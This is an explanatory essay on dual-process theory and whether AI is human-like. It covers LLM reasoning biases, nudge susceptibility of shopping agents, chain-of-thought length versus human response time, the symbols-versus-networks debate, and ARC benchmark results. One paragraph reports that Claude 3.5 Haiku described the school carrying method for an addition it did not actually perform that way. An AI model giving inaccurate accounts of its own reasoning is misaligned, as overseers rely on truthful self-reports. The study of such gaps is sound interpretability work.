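Uncertainty and events help catch different mistakes, so a machine can use both to decide when to deliberate. An event can reveal a mistake that the fast module made with complete confidence, provided that the mistake has a visible effect and the machine can still recover. A delivery robot can try another route after finding a corridor blocked, but it has to detect a staircase before falling down it. Where mistakes are irreversible, the machine has to deliberate before it acts, even when the fast module's confidence is high. SOFAI's risk-aversion setting does this in a simple way, by requiring more trust in the fast module when more is at stake, but someone still has to specify the stakes.

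## What the combination says about human-like intelligence

A machine with a fast module, a slow module and a rule for switching between them has all the parts in Kahneman's picture of the mind. Calling it human-like can mean that it behaves as people do, that it works internally as people do, or that a machine needs the slow, logical part to reach human-level ability. These claims are independent. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same answers as a careful person but works differently, and a machine could match human ability without making any of the usual human mistakes. Much of the recent evidence on these claims comes from language models.

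### Intuitive errors that came and went

If language models think like people, they should make the same mistakes on trick questions. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new puzzles modeled on the bat-and-ball problem, so that no model could have seen them in training. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave on day 60, and the solver must say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59. The study compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models.

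| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models interpreted the puzzles well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and GPT-3 did so more often than people. These errors largely disappeared with ChatGPT. The same pattern appeared on 50 trick questions that need no mathematics, like the one about Moses and the Ark. GPT-3 missed the trick 72% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 detected it 88% of the time.

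Chain of thought explains only part of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to answer as briefly as possible, with no reasoning, it still solved 88% of the puzzles. GPT-3 also improved without writing any steps, from 0% to 78% on the bat-and-ball type, after it was given 30 solved examples. De Neys similarly attributes people's correct intuitions to practice. But all these models are now obsolete, and language models made humanlike errors only for a time before they began to do better than people.

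### Nudges with reasoning on and off

Newer experiments test choices instead of puzzles. A nudge changes how options appear to steer people towards one of them, without removing any option or changing its price. Under dual-process theory, deliberation should weaken nudges such as a preselected product, which works on people who don't stop to think, and strengthen nudges such as a note about other customers' opinions, which works only on people who take it into account.

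Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* by adapting an earlier experiment with human shoppers. They sent 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online grocery, where each agent chose one of two products in six categories. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half of them with reasoning turned off and half with it set to high. Some agents found one product in each pair already selected. Others saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The nudged product varied, so agents would pick it half the time if the nudge had no effect.

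| Chose the nudged product | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The averages fit the theory, but they combine models that behaved differently. Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mainly in the larger models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share keeping the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%. Reasoning strengthened the effect of customer satisfaction mainly in the smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where the share choosing the product with the satisfaction label rose from 91% to 99%. The pattern that looks like human dual-process thinking therefore comes largely from averaging across models. It is also debatable whether following the satisfaction label is a bias, because an agent that knows nothing about its user's taste in pasta has good reason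 to buy the brand that other customers liked.

The agents responded to both nudges more strongly than the people in the original experiment had. A direct comparison on another task gave a similar result for most models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used a game in which players choose one of several baskets of prizes and can pay a small fee to reveal each prize's hidden value. People chose a certain basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it out and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and several others took the default every time. The strongest reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, accepted it about as often as people did.

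More reasoning did not always make a model more human-like, though. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time, but at medium effort it did so less often than people. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) identifies tasks on which thinking makes people perform worse and a chain of thought can make models perform worse too. Deliberation therefore changes behaviour in both people and models, sometimes in the same direction, but the size of the change depends on the model and the task.

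### Thinking time and chain length

A more precise comparison uses effort, since people take longer over hard problems and reasoning models write more tokens. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether the same problems demand more effort from both. They gave people and models seven types of problem, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' tokens, as MIT News describes in *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another, took the most.

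The measure of agreement was the correlation r, which is 1 if two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that, within a single type of problem, the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought and human response time ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average as 0.57 and the correlation across the seven types as 0.97. The within-type figure is the better test, because the 0.97 comes from only seven averages and mostly reflects the fact that a grid puzzle takes more work than a sum. A correlation of 0.57 means that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times.

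Even that agreement could come partly from something trivial, such as the length of the question. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed this effect statistically. The 120 participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. The form of such a question doesn't show how hard it is.

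Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. With length removed, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. They were higher when Arthur averaged over many runs of the same model, which suggests that a single chain of thought is a noisy measure of effort. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning and was only told to think step by step, reached 0.20, which was not reliably lower than the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart, R1.

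The models and people also tended to get the same items wrong. People were right on 82.5% of the items that R1 answered correctly and on 47.8% of those it missed. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. The items themselves could also explain the shared errors. With two options, 47.8% is close to chance, so some of the items R1 missed may have no clearly better answer, or the answer key may be wrong. The researchers who built the collection had also deliberately kept the pairs that an earlier language model was least able to tell apart.

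The agreement does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 made-up words that look real. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on the words that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general link between token counts and human processing time. Reasoning length seems to track human effort best on problems that people and models both solve in stages.

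### What a match can show about the mechanism

Similar errors or response times are weak evidence that two systems work alike, because different procedures are often slow or error-prone on the same problems. Suppose a person multiplies with the column method taught in school, while a machine multiplies by repeated addition. Both take longer on 34 × 27 than on 3 × 4, so their times will correlate well across ordinary problems. The difference shows up in their times only on problems like 12 × 1,000, where the person writes down 12,000 almost at once but the machine adds 12 a thousand times.

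*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle behind this example, that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of showing that the claim was false. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, complain that researchers who compare neural networks with people seldom meet this standard. They consider it especially important for opaque models with many adjustable parameters.

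Hu and Wang summarise three published objections of this sort to De Varda's study. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long chains even for 2 + 2. They suspected that it had learned to be verbose on certain kinds of question. Hu questioned whether the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer. Dujmović compared the models and people to cars and birds, which can behave alike in some respects without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim models and people distribute effort similarly, not that they use the same algorithm.

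Hu and Wang then ran two open models at three effort settings on six of the tasks. The correlations with human time stayed nearly the same, which they interpret as evidence that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so the experiment could hardly have produced a different result. Their arithmetic comparisons are more informative. When numbers appear as digits, people take longer over sums that involve carrying, such as 27 + 35, but the effect is small and unreliable when the numbers appear as words. The larger model showed the same difference. A general tendency to verbosity would not produce this pattern, although a step-by-step procedure quite unlike the human one still might.

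Training also matters. When developers distil a reasoning model's chains of thought into a smaller model, the smaller model writes similar text, but in one study the average correlation between its effort and the time people took was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original. Text that resembles human deliberation therefore does not guarantee that a model's effort rises and falls as it does in people.

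The prize game shows that similar scores can result from different ways of choosing. With a default available, people earned 175 points on average, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. People bought a few pieces of information and accepted the default if it looked good, whereas some models accepted it automatically. Cherep and colleagues found that nearly every model differed from people in how much information it uncovered before choosing. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed hardly any values, while GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns.

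Looking inside a model is more direct. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass. One set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the total while another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which it had learned from text but not used. People similarly justify their choice in Wason's card puzzle by a logic that played no part in it. The finding still counts against the claim that the model adds as people do, because the test could have supported that claim instead.

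### The case for explicit rules

Similarity to people does not settle whether machines need a logic module, because that is a question about ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to be supplemented with symbols. Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* repeats a list of what deep learning lacked: a way to represent causes, abstract ideas such as "sibling" or "identical to", logical inference, and general knowledge about what objects are for.

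In an early experiment, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly but turned 1111 into 1110. Each output unit had its own weights, and the last unit had never had to produce a 1. A person who sees the same examples usually concludes that the output is identical to the input, whatever the input is. That rule contains a variable, which the network had no way to represent.

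Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb make a related argument in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020). They propose training networks on data and then extracting symbolic rules from the trained networks. A rule that begins "for every x" also applies to cases unlike any in the data.

Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that people learn so quickly from so little data because they build models of how things come about and reuse parts of those models. In 2015, Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had built a program that represents a handwritten character as a short procedure for drawing it, stroke by stroke. The program saw one example of an unfamiliar letter and had to find the same letter among 20 characters drawn by someone else. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard image network.

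### Deliberation inside the network

Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio accept most of this diagnosis, but in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) they propose building deliberation into the network itself. The network would consist of many small modules, each with knowledge about one thing. At each step, attention would select a few of them and pass their results through a narrow channel, much as working memory holds only a few items. A module that had learned how a dropped ball falls could be reused for a dropped cup. They object to attaching a conventional logic program because symbolic search quickly becomes unmanageable and hand-written symbols have no learned connection to what the machine perceives.

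Lake himself later supplied evidence for the neural side. In 2023, he and Marco Baroni taught people a tiny invented language in which, for example, one word meant a red circle and another meant "three times". They tested whether people could combine the words in new ways. An ordinary transformer with no built-in symbols did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes. Its success depended on practice with a long series of other invented languages, which taught it to learn such rules from a few examples.

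Reasoning models are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that AI needs a separate logic module. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed the proof assistant Lean to reach silver. The machine-checked research proofs of 2026 do use a logical program, but it verifies the argument, which a model has to find.

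Defenders of symbols can correctly reply that a chain of thought is a sequence of symbols and that many models also write and run code. A chain of thought stores intermediate results in a discrete form that later steps can reuse, which is much of what Marcus wanted, but it has no built-in guarantee that each step follows from the last. So a machine can reason at a high level without a solver whose rules are sound by construction. The claim that it needs symbols of some kind has not been refuted, but it is now so broad that it gives little reason to prefer one design over another.

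### Grid puzzles as a test

ARC is a good test for comparing the designs because its puzzles need almost no factual knowledge and each has its own rule. François Chollet, who introduced it in 2019, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, which can be up to 30 squares on a side and use up to ten colours. In one puzzle, the input grids contain grey stripes of different heights, and in the output grids the tallest stripe is blue, the shortest is red and the others are gone. The solver is then given a new input and has to produce its output grid with every square correct.

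Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, built a solver explicitly on dual-process theory. It represents each object in a grid by a long list of numbers, or vector, and uses two operations to store structured facts in it. Binding, written ⊛, ties a value to a role, and addition combines several such pairs. A small dog becomes

a = SIZE ⊛ SMALL + SPECIES ⊛ DOG

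To find the animal's size, the program binds the vector a to the inverse of SIZE. The first term becomes approximately SMALL, and the second becomes something like random noise. The program removes the noise by choosing the stored vector most similar to the result. One list of numbers can thus hold symbols that a program can query and also serve as input to a neural network. For ARC, the roles are an object's colour, centre and shape.

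The solver works in three stages:

1. It abduces what happened in each example. It tries up to six definitions of an object, such as "touching squares of one colour", and looks for the smallest set of actions that turns the input objects into the output objects.
2. It induces rules for when each action applies. Small networks learn the conditions, and the solver tests which properties matter by leaving out one example at a time and predicting it from the others.
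3. It applies the rules to the new grid.

Quick comparisons between vectors act as System 1. They suggest which definition of an object to try first and which input object probably became which output object. System 2 is the search through the remaining possibilities.

The solver scored 94.5% on simplified puzzles, where the solution is always to move certain objects by one square. On the original ARC, it scored 10.8% on the training puzzles and 3.0% on the harder evaluation puzzles. It found rules that reproduced all the examples for 48.8% of the training puzzles, but in most of those cases the rules failed on the new grid. It is also limited to 11 built-in operations. It solved only 12% of one-dimensional puzzles that required flipping a pattern, because it has no operation for flipping and can't invent one. Joffe and Eliasmith call it the most cognitively plausible ARC solver so far. They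 base this on its design and on what is known about how people approach the puzzles, but they didn't compare its errors or timing with people's.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues compared the two approaches by training two copies of the same language model on the same artificial puzzles. One copy wrote Python programs, and a computer ran them on the examples and discarded any program that didn't fit. The other predicted the output grid without stating a rule. The two copies solved noticeably different puzzles. Programs did better when the rule involved exact counting or several operations in a row, and direct prediction did better when the rule depended on a loose visual impression. Together they solved about 57% of the evaluation puzzles, well above what either solved alone.

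This is probably the best evidence for combining two kinds of processing, because only the method of reaching the answer differed. But both halves were neural networks, and the logical part was an ordinary Python interpreter.

General reasoning models have since overtaken both systems. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden ARC puzzles, at an estimated $200 per puzzle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored much higher at a small fraction of the price.

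| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64% | 60% |
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Induction and transduction combined | 57% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 96.0% ($7 per puzzle) | 84.6% ($14 per puzzle) |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since the Gemini scores come from hidden puzzles and the others mostly from public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, estimates that paying people to solve them costs about $17 per puzzle. Google has not fully explained how Deep Think works, but nothing it has disclosed suggests a separate logic solver or a hand-written list of grid operations. The ARC results are fairly clear evidence that high scores do not require an explicit logic module.

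The evidence about learning from few examples is less clear. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, whereas people usually meet the format for the first time. The models also have far more general experience. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Solving a puzzle from three examples after that much training doesn't show that a model acquires skills as efficiently as a person.

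ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to addressing that question. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so players must find out by trial what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. People could complete all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Launch scores can become outdated quickly, however, as they did on ARC-AGI-2, where models also started in single figures but passed the average person within a year.

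### Valiant's three capacities

Leslie Valiant offers a different standard for human-like intelligence in *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024). He argues that educability sets people apart, by which he means the combined ability to learn from examples, learn from explicit instruction, and chain together what they have learned in either way to deal with a new situation. A new cook might learn from experience how hot their oven runs, read that chicken must reach 74°C, and use both facts to decide how long to roast one.

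The definition does not require a logic module, although Valiant's own Robust Logic is one way to do the chaining. The definition also separates people from other animals better than the distinction between System 1 and System 2 does. Many animals learn from examples and some can plan, but none can learn a body of theory by being told it.

Most of the combined systems only partly combine learning from examples, taking instruction and chaining rules. MetaAbd learns from examples and chains its rules, but its instruction is background knowledge that a programmer has written in logical form. Current language models do all three to some degree within one conversation. They can pick up a pattern from a few examples, follow rules stated in plain words, and combine the two in a chain of thought, though any long chain of learned steps risks error.

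Combined systems are weaker at retaining what they learn. A person who learns a card game on Monday can play it on Friday and use it to understand a similar game a year later. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it loses what it learned there unless its software saves notes or its developers train it again. Notes help with facts and explicit rules, but much less with skills that come from practice. DreamCoder keeps the functions it discovers and trains its network to use them, which is closer to how people build on what they know. However, it does this only for short programs in a narrow domain.
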